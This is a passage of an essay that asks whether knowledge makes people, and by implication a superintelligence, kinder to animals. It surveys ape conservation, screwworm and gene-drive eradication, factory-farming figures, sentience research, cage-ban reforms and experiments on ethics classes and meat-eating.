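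Borneo lost about 148,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, according to Maria Voigt and colleagues (2018). Orangutan density fell fastest where people cleared forest for plantations, but most of the lost animals had lived in forest that was still standing, which suggests that people killed many of them. Truly Santika and colleagues (2022) found that governments and charities had spent more than $1 billion on orangutan conservation over two decades. The money slowed the decline but did not end it, and it helped most where it paid for habitat protection and patrols.

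Mountain gorillas are the conservation success among the great apes. They live in the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, and in and around Bwindi, a forest in Uganda. The Virunga population fell to about 250 in 1981 and had risen to 604 by 2016. Martha Robbins and colleagues (2011) compared Virunga groups that were used to people with groups that were not. Trackers visited the groups used to people every day, and vets freed the gorillas from snares and treated their wounds and infections. Those groups grew by 4.1% a year, while the others, which had only the ordinary protection of patrols and a park boundary, shrank by 0.7%.

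Tourism pays for much of this care. Rwanda charges most foreign visitors $1,500 for an hour with the gorillas, so the government has a strong financial reason to keep them alive. All the world's mountain gorillas live on about 800 square kilometres, roughly the area of New York City. Farms reach the forest edge, so the population cannot spread unless people give up land. As numbers rose in one part of the Virungas, groups met and fought more often, more infants died, and population growth slowed (Caillaud et al., 2020).

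Musk is right that nobody is trying to exterminate chimpanzees. But most of the harm to apes comes from people who have nothing against them and want timber, farmland, meat or ore, and general goodwill has not prevented it. Even the best result is about a thousand gorillas living in an area that humans chose, many of them under daily supervision, and the money for their protection depends on visitors continuing to come.

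### Removing a species on purpose

Knowledge also lets people get rid of species more efficiently. The maggots of the New World screwworm, a fly, eat the living flesh of cattle, deer and occasionally people. In the 1930s the American entomologist Edward Knipling realised that a female usually mates only once. If she mates with a sterile male, she leaves no offspring. If there are *N* wild flies of each sex, each generation would normally replace itself, and workers release *S* sterile males, the next generation will have

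**N × N / (N + S)**

flies of each sex. With 2 million sterile males in every generation, a million wild flies of each sex disappear quickly.

| Generation | Wild flies of each sex | Sterile males per wild male | Females that mate in vain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 86% |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 98% |
| 4 | 1,107 | 1,807 | 99.9% |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | – | – |

Hunting becomes more expensive as animals become rarer, but sterile males search for mates themselves, so this method becomes more effective as the flies become rarer. Real populations can grow fast in warm weather, so the programmes needed far larger releases. The programmes eliminated the fly from the United States by 1982 and from the rest of North and Central America, as far as eastern Panama, by 2006. It survived in South America and on some Caribbean islands, later spread past the barrier in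 Panama, and reached Mexico again in November 2024.

Ranchers wanted the screwworm gone to protect their cattle, but wild animals benefited too. When the fly turned up in the Florida Keys in 2016, it killed 135 of the roughly 1,000 Key deer, an endangered subspecies, before officials eliminated it by releasing sterile males.

Malaria mosquitoes cause far more human suffering. Malaria killed about 600,000 people in 2024, most of them young African children. A gene drive could reduce the number of mosquitoes that spread the disease, without the need for constant releases. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and it can spread even if it harms the species. Kyros Kyrou and colleagues (2018) built one that disrupts a gene for female development in *Anopheles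 gambiae*, a major carrier of malaria. Females with two altered copies could neither bite nor lay eggs, and caged populations died out within 7 to 11 generations.

Supporters argue that more people die with every year of delay and that the ecological harm would be small. Only a few dozen of the about 3,500 mosquito species spread malaria. A review by Tilly Collins and colleagues (2019) found no predator that depends on *Anopheles gambiae* alone. In Singer's view, the loss of a species is not wrong in itself, but the pain of a deer with screwworm is a reason to act.

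Opponents answer that extinction is permanent and that ecologists have overlooked important links between species before. Many also think a species has value whether or not anyone needs it. A gene drive would cross borders, so one country could make the decision for its neighbours. Some researchers would rather keep the mosquitoes but alter them so that they can no longer carry the parasite. Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, concluded that deliberate extinction could be acceptable, but only extremely rarely, and thought the screwworm might qualify.

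Everyone in this dispute is informed and cares about suffering. A well-informed and kind agent could still decide to remove a species if it cared more about that species' victims. Such a decision is especially dangerous for the weaker species because it rests on the agent's estimate of the harm, which may be wrong. So far humans have been cautious about gene drives. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso stopped the work of Target Malaria, a research group that had been releasing genetically modified mosquitoes that did not carry a gene drive. Two months later the IUCN's members narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wildlife.

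## Did learning that animals feel change how farms treat them?

Farm species are in no danger of extinction, so kindness to them concerns how each animal lives and dies. Learning about animals' sentience is therefore most likely to make people kinder to them. Scientists have learned a great deal about sentience since the 1960s. Over the same decades, farmers moved most of their chickens and pigs into crowded sheds, helped by other scientists' research on nutrition, drugs and breeding.

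### How chickens moved indoors

Before the 1920s, farmers could not keep chickens indoors for long. Chicks need vitamin D to build bone, and their skin makes it in sunlight. Flocks shut in over the winter developed rickets. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin showed that cod liver oil or ultraviolet light prevented it. With vitamin D in the feed, farmers could keep full sheds all year. In 1923 a Delaware farmer, Cecile Steele, received 500 chicks by mistake instead of 50. She raised them for meat at such a profit that within three years she had room for 10,000.

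Disease spreads quickly among crowded animals, and antibiotics helped to control it. In the late 1940s Robert Stokstad and Thomas Jukes of the American drug company Lederle, looking for a cheap source of vitamin B12, fed chicks the leftovers from making an antibiotic. The chicks grew faster than the vitamin could explain. In 1951 American regulators let farmers mix antibiotics into feed without a prescription. Antibiotics, vaccines and drugs against gut parasites together made very large flocks practical. Antibiotics may be less essential now, since the European Union banned them as growth promoters in 2006 and its farmers did not go back to small flocks.

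Breeders also changed the birds. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised three strains of meat chicken on the same feed. Breeders had left two of them unchanged since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At eight weeks the birds weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms, and the difference must have come from their genes. Many modern birds struggle to carry this weight. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) assessed 51,000 British meat chickens at about 40 days old, close to the age of slaughter. About 28% walked poorly and 3% could hardly walk. The parents of these birds have to live longer, so farmers ration their food to stop them growing too heavy to breed. This leaves them hungry much of the time.

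### How many animals people kill

People slaughtered 2,400 chickens, 47 pigs and 10 cows every second in 2022, according to Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*. That is about 76 billion chickens in the year, up from fewer than 7 billion in 1961, while the human population grew only about 2.6-fold. With eleven times as many chickens, total suffering would have stayed level only if the average chicken suffered less than a tenth as much as in 1961.

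The table below shows the FAO's 2021 counts for all the main species, as reported by the trade news site Green Queen. The estimates for fish come from Alison Mood, Phil Brooke and their colleagues.

| Animals | Killed per year |
|---|---|
| Chickens | 73 billion |
| Ducks | 4.3 billion |
| Pigs | 1.4 billion |
| Turkeys | 626 million |
| Sheep | 600 million |
| Goats | 495 million |
| Cattle | 322 million |
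| Farmed fish (2019) | 78–171 billion |
| Wild fish (average for 2000–2019) | 1.1–2.2 trillion |

The numbers for fish are much less certain because fisheries report their catch in tonnes. Mood and Brooke divided the tonnage of each species by a range of likely body weights, so an error in the weight of a small, common fish such as the Peruvian anchoveta can change the total by many billions. The figures exclude shrimps, although people farm hundreds of billions of them.

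In the United States, an estimated 75% of cattle, 98% of laying hens, 99% of pigs and more than 99.9% of meat chickens live on factory farms, according to *US Factory Farming Estimates* (Anthis, 2024). No government records these numbers, and "factory farm" has no agreed definition, so Anthis used farm size as a substitute. He took the number of animals on farms of each size from the 2022 farm census, and assumed that every farm the Environmental Protection Agency's thresholds would class as a medium or large concentrated animal feeding operation is a factory farm. A medium-sized operation confines at least 300 cattle or 37,500 chickens for at least 45 days a year, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023).

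The estimate is a better guide to the scale of American farming than to conditions inside the sheds, because the number of animals on a farm doesn't show how much space each one has. More than 40% of American hens now live outside cages, but nearly all of them are in flocks large enough to count as factory-farmed.

The best-known world figure is less reliable. *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019) estimates that 74% of farmed land animals, about 23 billion of the 31 billion alive at any time, are factory farmed. It relies heavily on an estimate from the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, and warns that the institute's method was unclear. Including farmed fish, nearly all of which live in crowded conditions, raises the share above 90%. The numbers are likely to rise further, since the research group Rethink Priorities forecasts that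 people will slaughter roughly 270% more farmed animals, including insects, each year by 2033.

### What scientists learned about feeling

Most farmers knew that pigs can feel pain without being told by scientists, and the British Parliament banned cruelty to cattle in 1822. For much of the twentieth century, though, many scientists avoided discussing animals' feelings because they could not observe those feelings directly. Farmers could therefore argue that a hen that grew and laid well must be content.

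In 1964 the British campaigner Ruth Harrison described the new farms in *Animal Machines*, and the public reaction led the government to appoint a committee under the zoologist Roger Brambell. In its 1965 report, the committee rejected the idea that high output proves good welfare and recommended that every farm animal have enough room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs. Parliament responded in 1968 by making it an offence to cause farm animals unnecessary pain or distress, but it left most of the detail to voluntary codes, and cages too small for a hen to spread her wings stayed legal until 2012.

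The Brambell committee had relied partly on human intuition to judge what hens needed, and researchers soon began to test such judgements on the animals themselves. The committee had objected to floors of fine wire mesh, but when Barry Hughes and Arthur Black (1973) let hens choose, the hens preferred the fine mesh to the heavier wire that the committee had recommended. Later experimenters measured how much hens wanted something by how hard they would work to get it. Ordinary battery cages had no nest box, and Jonathan Cooper and Michael Appleby (2003) found that a hen about to lay will push as hard to reach one as she will to reach food after several hours without any.

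It was less clear whether fish feel pain. Lynne Sneddon and colleagues (2003) found nerve endings in trout that respond to damage, then injected acid or bee venom into the lips of some of the fish. These trout rocked from side to side and took much longer to start eating again, and some of those given acid rubbed their lips on the gravel. Morphine reduced these effects. Critics such as the neuroscientist Brian Key answer that fish lack the layered cortex that produces pain in humans, so they could behave this way without feeling anything. But birds also lack a cortex like ours, and hardly anyone doubts that they feel pain.

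Two declarations recorded how far opinion had moved. In the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness (2012), a group of neuroscientists stated that mammals, birds and some other animals, including octopuses, have the brain structures that generate consciousness. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), signed by hundreds of scientists and philosophers, states that there is strong support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It adds that ignoring this possibility is irresponsible in decisions that affect an animal. Neither declaration contains new experiments, and people who disagreed had no reason to sign. The declarations are good evidence of what many specialists believe, but governments and farmers don't have to follow them.

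### How a review changed British law

Octopuses and crabs are the clearest case of scientists changing the law. In 2020 the British government was preparing a law on animal sentience and commissioned a review of the evidence on two groups. The cephalopods include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and the decapods include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and judged each kind of animal by eight criteria:

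1. It has nerve endings that detect damage.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the two.
4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics change its response to injury.
5. It weighs a threat against a possible reward.
6. It protects itself in flexible ways, for example by tending a wound.
7. It learns to associate events, beyond merely getting used to them.
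8. It seeks out painkillers when injured.

One test of the fifth criterion comes from Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel (2009), who gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were less likely to leave a shell of a kind they preferred, which a simple reflex would not explain. For the eighth criterion, Robyn Crook (2021) found that octopuses injected with acid came to prefer a chamber where they had received an anaesthetic, while uninjured octopuses did not.

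No single criterion proves sentience, so Birch and colleagues graded the animals by how many criteria each met with high or very high confidence. Meeting seven counted as very strong evidence of sentience, five as strong and three as substantial.

| Animals | Criteria met | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
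| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Below the threshold |

Low scores reflect a lack of research, as the team found no good evidence that any of these animals failed a criterion. Penaeid shrimps, the family most shrimp farmers raise, have hardly been studied. Birch and colleagues nevertheless recommended protecting every species in both groups. They pointed out that existing law covers all vertebrates based on research on a few, such as rats.

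The government agreed on the day it published the review. LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) quotes Lord Goldsmith, the animal welfare minister, as saying, "The science is now clear." Parliament passed the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act in April 2022. Ministers acted within months on evidence about animals that most voters seldom think about, as one would expect if knowledge drives concern.

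The act requires little of anyone, however. It set up a committee that can report on whether ministers have paid "all due regard" to animals' welfare when making policy, and the minister responsible must reply within three months. Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), from the British environment and farming department, explain that welfare need not take precedence over other aims. The committee's recommendations must also respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Animals as sentient beings* notes that Parliament did not place a duty on the government itself, which people might have gone to court to enforce.

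Birch and colleagues had also asked for both groups to be covered by the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it a crime to cause unnecessary suffering to an animal in one's care. The Act still did not cover them in 2026, according to Crustacean Compassion's campaign page *Join the #PodSquad*. Their review also recommended banning the boiling of live animals wherever a more humane method is available. In Defra's *Animal Welfare Strategy for England*, the government promised guidance that live boiling is not acceptable, but not a new law. In November 2026, the Animal Welfare Committee (2026), which advises the government, still listed its own review of decapod welfare among projects to start later.

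### What the battery-cage ban did for hens

The European battery-cage ban affected far more animals. In 1999, after its scientific advisers had criticised the cages, the EU gave farmers until 2012 to stop using them. The cages gave each hen 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper, and had no nest, perch or litter. Farmers could switch to "enriched" cages, which must include all three and give each hen at least 750 square centimetres. Thirteen countries missed the deadline, but nearly all the old cages were gone within a couple of years.

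Hens in enriched cages lay in the nests and sleep on the perches, but they cannot run, fly or dust-bathe properly. Many farmers went further and switched to barns or free range, partly because supermarkets wanted cage-free eggs. By 2025 about 135 million hens, 34.5% of the EU's flock, remained in enriched cages, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026).

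Hens still have welfare problems outside cages. In barns, they can peck one another to death, and early cage-free flocks often had higher death rates than caged flocks. Cynthia Schuck-Paim and colleagues (2021) analysed records from 6,040 flocks in 16 countries and found that this difference shrank as farmers gained experience and had disappeared in recent flocks. Broken breastbones have been harder to prevent. Ida Thøfner and colleagues (2021) examined hens from 40 Danish flocks and found that the share with fractures ranged from 50% to 98% across enriched-cage flocks and from 53% to 100% across cage-free flocks. Whatever their housing, hens are still small birds bred to lay about 300 large eggs a year.

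### Promises in 2026

Campaigners next sought an EU ban on all farm cages. The animal welfare group Compassion in World Farming launched the End the Cage Age petition in 2018, and nearly 1.4 million people signed. In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It never did, and the petition's organisers sued. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had to publish a new timetable for any action it still intended to take. *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026), from The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, explains that the judges did not order a ban. The institute worries that the Commission may respond to future petitions by promising less.

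In July 2026 the Commission said it would propose rules for hens and meat chickens by the end of the year and for pigs by July 2027, but left out ducks and rabbits, according to the Danish farming news site Økologisk Nu (*Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"*, 2026). The Commission's work programme for 2027 mentions none of these reforms. A leaked draft, which officials expected to present on 9 December, would give egg farmers 12 years to remove their cages, so some hens could stay caged until 2040. It would also end the killing of newly hatched male chicks. EU hatcheries kill about 330 million of these chicks a year because they lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Machines can now identify male embryos inside the egg, so hatcheries can stop the killing without feeding millions of unwanted birds.

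Britain has proposed ending enriched cages by 2032. Sows spend about a month around each birth in farrowing crates, where they can't turn round, although room to do so was on the Brambell committee's list in 1965. The government has said only that it will explore how to move away from these crates, according to FTB Chambers' *Barking up the Right Tree*, a summary by lawyers.

The US federal Animal Welfare Act excludes animals raised for food, and the government does not apply the federal law on humane slaughter to poultry. States have done more, and about ten have passed laws against cages for hens. Large majorities of voters in Massachusetts (2016) and California (2018) approved laws that also ban the sale of eggs and pork from closely confined animals, wherever the farm is. Pork producers challenged California's law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. When bird flu drove up the price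 of eggs in early 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free rules for 120 days.

American companies have also changed what they buy. McDonald's promised in 2015 to stop using eggs from caged hens in the United States and did so about two years early. The share of American hens outside cages rose from roughly a tenth in 2016 to more than 40% in 2025, though the grocers Walmart and Kroger fell short of their 2025 pledges. Companies have done much less for meat chickens. Hundreds signed the Better Chicken Commitment, a promise to use slower-growing breeds and give the birds more space, but few are close to keeping it, and several large British restaurant chains, including KFC and Nando's, have backed out.

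### Why knowledge changed so little

Some psychologists think people protect their habits by believing less in animals' minds. Brock Bastian, Steve Loughnan and colleagues (2012) asked meat eaters to rate the mental capacities of a cow or a sheep. They gave lower ratings when they had read that the animal would go to an abattoir than when they had read that it would stay in its field. In another experiment, people who expected to taste beef or lamb within minutes attributed less of a mind to the animal than people who expected to taste apples did. Here the behaviour shaped the belief, which is the reverse of what people would want if they hope knowledge leads to kindness.

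Piazza and Loughnan (2016) found that new evidence of an animal's intelligence can affect people less when the animal is one they eat. Participants generally thought that intelligence made an animal more deserving of moral concern. They applied this principle to tapirs and to an imaginary alien species, but much less to pigs.

Many participants in such studies were students, and questionnaire ratings may not predict what people do. The officials responsible for reform also often accept the evidence in full, so motivated denial cannot be the main reason reform is slow. British slaughterhouses stun most pigs with carbon dioxide, which forms an acid on the wet lining of the nose and throat. The pigs gasp and try to escape before they pass out. Government advisers asked ministers in 2003 to end the practice within five years, but the government did not begin to consult the public on ending it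 until October 2026. Defra's *Consultation on Carbon Dioxide Stunning of Pigs* describes the evidence of pain and distress as "well known". It also mentions clear evidence that other gases would work better, and the need to keep the industry economically viable.

Because shoppers are far from the animals, they can avoid asking how farms treat them. In a 2017 poll cited in Sentience Institute's *99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, study shows* (2019), 75% of American adults believed they usually bought humane products. Most of them must have been wrong, though some may have preferred not to check. Habit and price matter too. In 2016, when 78% of Massachusetts voters supported the ban, most eggs sold in the United States still came from caged hens. These voters may care about hens but see little point in paying more while their neighbours do not, and a law solves this by applying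 to everyone.

The best explanation is cost, which falls mainly on a small, well-organised group, as it does when governments cut harmful subsidies. The leaked EU draft puts the cost of its egg reforms at about 0.3 euro cents an egg, or about one euro a year for someone who eats an egg every day. A farmer with 100,000 hens laying 300 eggs each would face an extra €90,000 a year unless buyers paid more. Apelblat (2026), in *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*, mentions reports that large farming interests lobbied against the cage ban. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the lobbying mattered, because the Commission refused to show its files to the petition's organisers and the court let that refusal stand.

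Differences between reforms support this explanation. A study for European poultry producers estimated that the Better Chicken Commitment would add more than a third to the cost of a kilogram of meat. The industry may have exaggerated, but the slower-growing birds clearly need more feed and space. This reform has made far less progress than cage-free eggs, even though scientists understand the suffering of meat chickens just as well as that of laying hens, and people kill many more meat chickens. By contrast, Birch and colleagues were convinced that nobody could farm octopuses, which are solitary, humanely, and Washington and California banned octopus farming in 2024, when neither state had an octopus industry to object.

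## Do better-informed people act more kindly towards animals?

The history of farming suggests that reform is slow mainly because it is costly. But history can't show the effect of knowledge alone, because in the same decades that people learned more about animals, they also became richer, moved to cities and stopped working alongside them. Studies of individuals can separate these influences better, and the most reliable of these studies are controlled experiments.

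### What one class changed

In 2017 the philosophers Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran an experiment at the University of California, Riverside, which they reported in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses one of two topics for one week. Half the discussion groups read a ten-page article in which James Rachels argues that people's enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering on factory farms, discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, and received a link to an optional film with footage from farms. The other groups read and discussed an article by Singer on giving to charity.

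Peter Singer and Bradford Cokelet expected the students to buy less meat, but Eric Schwitzgebel, who had studied whether ethics professors behave well, expected no detectable change.

They then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for the 495 students who had paid with their student cards. Their main analysis used purchases of at least $4.99, which left out most snacks and drinks. The table also includes the follow-up study's results.

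| Share of larger purchases containing meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: class on meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| 2017: class on charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| 2019: class on meat | 50.7% | 41.8% |
| 2019: no class | 52.0% | 53.0% |

In 2017, students made about one-eighth fewer meat purchases after the class on meat. Hardly any of them became vegetarian (the team found only one clear case), but many bought meat a little less often. The effect showed no sign of fading, though most students' receipts ended within two months of the class, so it is only certain to have lasted several weeks.

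Opinions changed more than purchases. Among students who had taken the class on meat, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. But students' opinions were only weakly correlated with how often they bought meat (−0.13), accounting for less than 2% of the variation. Some students may have eaten less meat without changing their minds, perhaps because the film disgusted them or because meatless meals had begun to seem normal.

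The experiment had several weaknesses. The team did not assign students to groups entirely at random, and every assistant who taught the class on meat was a vegetarian. The team also gave students $10 vouchers for one campus restaurant, and in each group about 10% of those who used them bought a meal without meat or fish. Only a third of the students used their vouchers, so this test could easily have missed a difference of six percentage points, and its result neither supports nor contradicts the receipts.

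The findings on meat may not generalise to other topics. In the class on charity, students who had read Singer's case against spending on luxuries were slightly less inclined to give luxuries up than students who hadn't. A good argument doesn't reliably move people towards its conclusion, and young Californians may be easier to persuade about meat than about most topics.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students in autumn 2019. This time every student in the three courses took the class on meat, and the comparison group was 226 students from outside those courses. This comparison is weaker because people who choose philosophy may differ from those who don't, but the two groups had bought meat at nearly the same rate beforehand. Receipts were available for only 113 of the students who took the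 class. Most of the assistants now ate meat, and the meat-eaters' students cut back about as much as the vegetarians' students did.

Half the discussion groups watched the film in class. It had no detectable effect on opinions. The share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 35% to 51% in the groups that saw it and from 37% to 56% in the others. The film may have affected what students bought. Counting purchases of every size, the share with meat fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw the film and from 30% to 25% among those who did not, though with so few students the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, seeing the animals had an effect on purchases that reading about them did not.

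Students who agreed after the class that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical still bought meat in 35% of their larger purchases, compared with 50% for students who did not agree. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to follow the students for a year or more, but the pandemic closed the campus restaurants.

### How other trials turned out

Other experiments have tracked students for longer, with mixed results. Andrew Jalil and two other economists gave five of ten economics classes at Occidental College a talk on meat's effects on the climate and on health. The share of those students' meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year, according to the summary by Schwitzgebel and colleagues. In a later paper (2023), Jalil's team analysed three years of purchases and reported a fall of 5.6 percentage points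 with no sign of a reversal. These results are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how long such effects last. The talk also gave students no reason to care about animals, so a similar fall in meat-eating can come from concern about health or the climate.

Facts about animals had less effect when students received them in a leaflet. Haile and colleagues (2021) handed out leaflets on animal welfare at a college and tracked about 200,000 meals over two academic years. They found no lasting effect overall. Men ate slightly less poultry and fish and women slightly less beef, but only for about two months. The leaflet and the Riverside class made much the same case, so the class may have had more effect because it included 50 minutes of discussion, in which students had to respond to the argument in front of other people.

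Films can also change what people intend without changing what they eat. Maya Mathur and colleagues (2021) showed volunteers a documentary about meat. Immediately afterwards, viewers were more likely to say they would eat less meat, but 12 days later they reported eating about as much as people who had watched something else.

In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) combined 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants. They included only studies that measured what people ate at least a day after the attempt to influence them. Across 112 attempts, consumption of meat and other animal products fell by an average of 0.07 standard deviations. This means the typical person in a treated group ate less of these products than about 53% of people in the untreated group did, compared with 50% if there were no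 effect.

Campaigns against red and processed meat had a larger average effect, at 0.25 standard deviations, but they may be bad for animals. Green and colleagues could not tell whether people ate more of other animal products instead. A steer yields more than a hundred times as much meat as a chicken, so someone who replaces beef with chicken for the sake of their heart or the climate will cause many more animals to die, and those animals usually live in worse conditions.

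Reviewers disagree about how much to trust the average. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praised the open data but objected that the team had guessed many effect sizes, left out small studies and not seriously assessed the risk of bias. Another reviewer, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1* (2025), found the statistics strong but the search for studies unconventional, and noted that earlier reviews with looser criteria had found larger effects. One would expect this difference if weaker studies overestimate effects.

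In *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, a trial in France, university students who pledged to eat less meat cut their consumption by more than a waiting group did during the month. Three months after that, both groups had reduced their consumption by the same amount from the start of the trial. Without the waiting group, researchers would have credited the pledge with a lasting reduction. People who volunteer for such a study are probably already thinking about eating less meat.

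### Do experts behave better?

Years of study might have a larger effect than a class that lasts less than an hour. Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers, so they compare experts with other people of similar education.

Ethics professors are a good group to examine because many have read and taught the arguments about animals for years. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) describes a 2009 survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects at American universities.

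| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Never ate it | 27% | 20% | 14% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have eaten mammal meat the night before. Schwitzgebel and Rust also found little difference between ethicists and other philosophers when they combined 17 measures of behaviour, including whether professors voted, answered students' emails and left rubbish behind at conferences. Ethicists fell short of the standard in 20.8% of observations and other philosophers in 21.1%.

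The figures on meat don't clearly show that studying ethics has no effect, though people often cite this work as proof of that. The sample was small enough that ethicists' true rate of eating mammals could have been 18 percentage points below that of professors outside philosophy, or slightly above it. About twice as many ethicists as professors outside philosophy ate no mammals at all. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019) repeated the survey in German-speaking countries. Vegetarianism was an exception to the general pattern there, since ethicists both held stricter views about it and reported behaving better.

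People who already worry about animals may choose to study ethics, in which case even the modest difference overstates the effect of studying it. On the other hand, professors in every field may have heard the main arguments as students and changed as much as they were going to. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest another reason why a class could influence students when a career seems not to influence professors: people take their standards largely from those around them, and an ethicist's colleagues mostly eat meat.

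Conservationists have a different kind of expertise. Andrew Balmford and colleagues surveyed 300 conservationists, 207 economists and 227 medics about ten areas of private life, including flights, diet, pets and energy use. *The environmental footprints of conservationists, economists and medics compared* (2017) reports the results. The conservationists' combined footprint was about 16% lower than the economists' and 7% lower than the medics', according to the University of Cambridge. They ate less meat, but the average conservationist still ate meat or fish five times a week and took nine flights a year, half of them for work. They also owned more cats and dogs, which eat meat, and many cats kill wild birds.

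Comparing professions is a poor test of knowledge, because the conservationists scored no higher than the economists on a quiz about environmental problems and how to reduce them. The quiz scores are more useful, and across all three groups, people who knew more did not have smaller footprints. Those who valued the environment more tended to have smaller footprints, whatever their job. Brendan Fisher, one of the researchers, said that economists who care about the environment behave as well as conservationists.

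The respondents chose to take part and reported their own behaviour, and nearly all were well-educated professionals. In such a narrow group, small differences in knowledge may not matter even if large ones do. A footprint is also a rough measure of kindness to animals, since flying less helps them only indirectly. Still, the respondents know why wildlife is disappearing, yet they behaved much like other people of their class when they had to make the sacrifice themselves.

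### Intelligence and ways of thinking

Intelligence is different from knowledge, but the hope that a superintelligence will be gentle rests partly on its intelligence. In *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood*, Gale, Deary and colleagues (2007) followed British people born in one week of April 1970. They had IQ scores at age 10 and answers about diet at age 30 for 8,170 people. Of these, 366 (4.5%) called themselves vegetarian, though a third of those 366 said they ate fish or chicken.

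The vegetarians had scored about five IQ points higher as children. An extra 15 points, or one standard deviation, multiplied the odds of being vegetarian by 1.38. Clever children also tend to come from better-off families and stay in education longer, so Gale and colleagues adjusted for sex, social class and qualifications, which reduced the figure to 1.20. In a group that is 4.5% vegetarian, multiplying the odds by 1.20 raises the share to only about 5.4%.

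The adjusted figure could be too low. If intelligent children become vegetarian because they learn more about animals at university, adjusting for qualifications removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The figure could also be too high, because vegetarianism was fashionable only in some social circles, and social class is a rough measure of who a person's friends are. Sex predicted vegetarianism much better than IQ did. About 6.4% of the women were vegetarian, compared with 2.4% of the men, and greater intelligence or knowledge among women is not a plausible explanation for that gap. The vegans had below-average IQ scores, but there were only nine of them.

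Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber (2019) measured attitudes more directly, with a questionnaire they built on speciesism. Its statements were about whether humans may use animals in ways they may not use people. Those who scored high also tended to score high on racism and sexism, and lower on empathy and open-minded thinking, meaning a willingness to look for evidence against one's own beliefs. This fits Singer's view that reasoning widens people's concern, but it is only a correlation, and politics or upbringing could produce both the thinking style and the attitude.

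In an experiment, Caviola and Valerio Capraro (2020) asked some participants to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason before choosing whom to help. Those who reasoned treated animals more equally, favouring dogs less over pigs and other species, but they also gave humans more priority over animals than the emotion group did. Reasoning seems to have led people to apply a principle more consistently, and most of them held that humans matter more. Singer would say they stopped reasoning too early. That may be so, but then whether the moral circle expands depends on what people believe at the start as well as on how well they reason.

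A comparison of children and adults also suggests that people who know more about animals are not always kinder to them. Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked 5- to 9-year-olds and adults whom to save from danger. Most of the children would save ten pigs rather than one human, while nearly all the adults would save one human rather than a hundred pigs. Adults know far more about pigs than young children do, but they have also grown up in a society that eats pigs. Some of the difference may come from adults' motivation to deny that animals have minds.

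### City life and love of wildlife

Americans' attitudes to wild animals have softened over the past few decades. Michael Manfredo, Tara Teel and their colleagues surveyed more than 43,000 people across all 50 states in 2018. They classed 35% as mutualists, who see wild animals as part of their community and deserving of care, and 28% as traditionalists, who think people should manage wildlife for human benefit. The rest held both views or neither. In the 19 western states that the team had also surveyed in 2004, the share of mutualists had risen by a few percentage points and the share of traditionalists had fallen.

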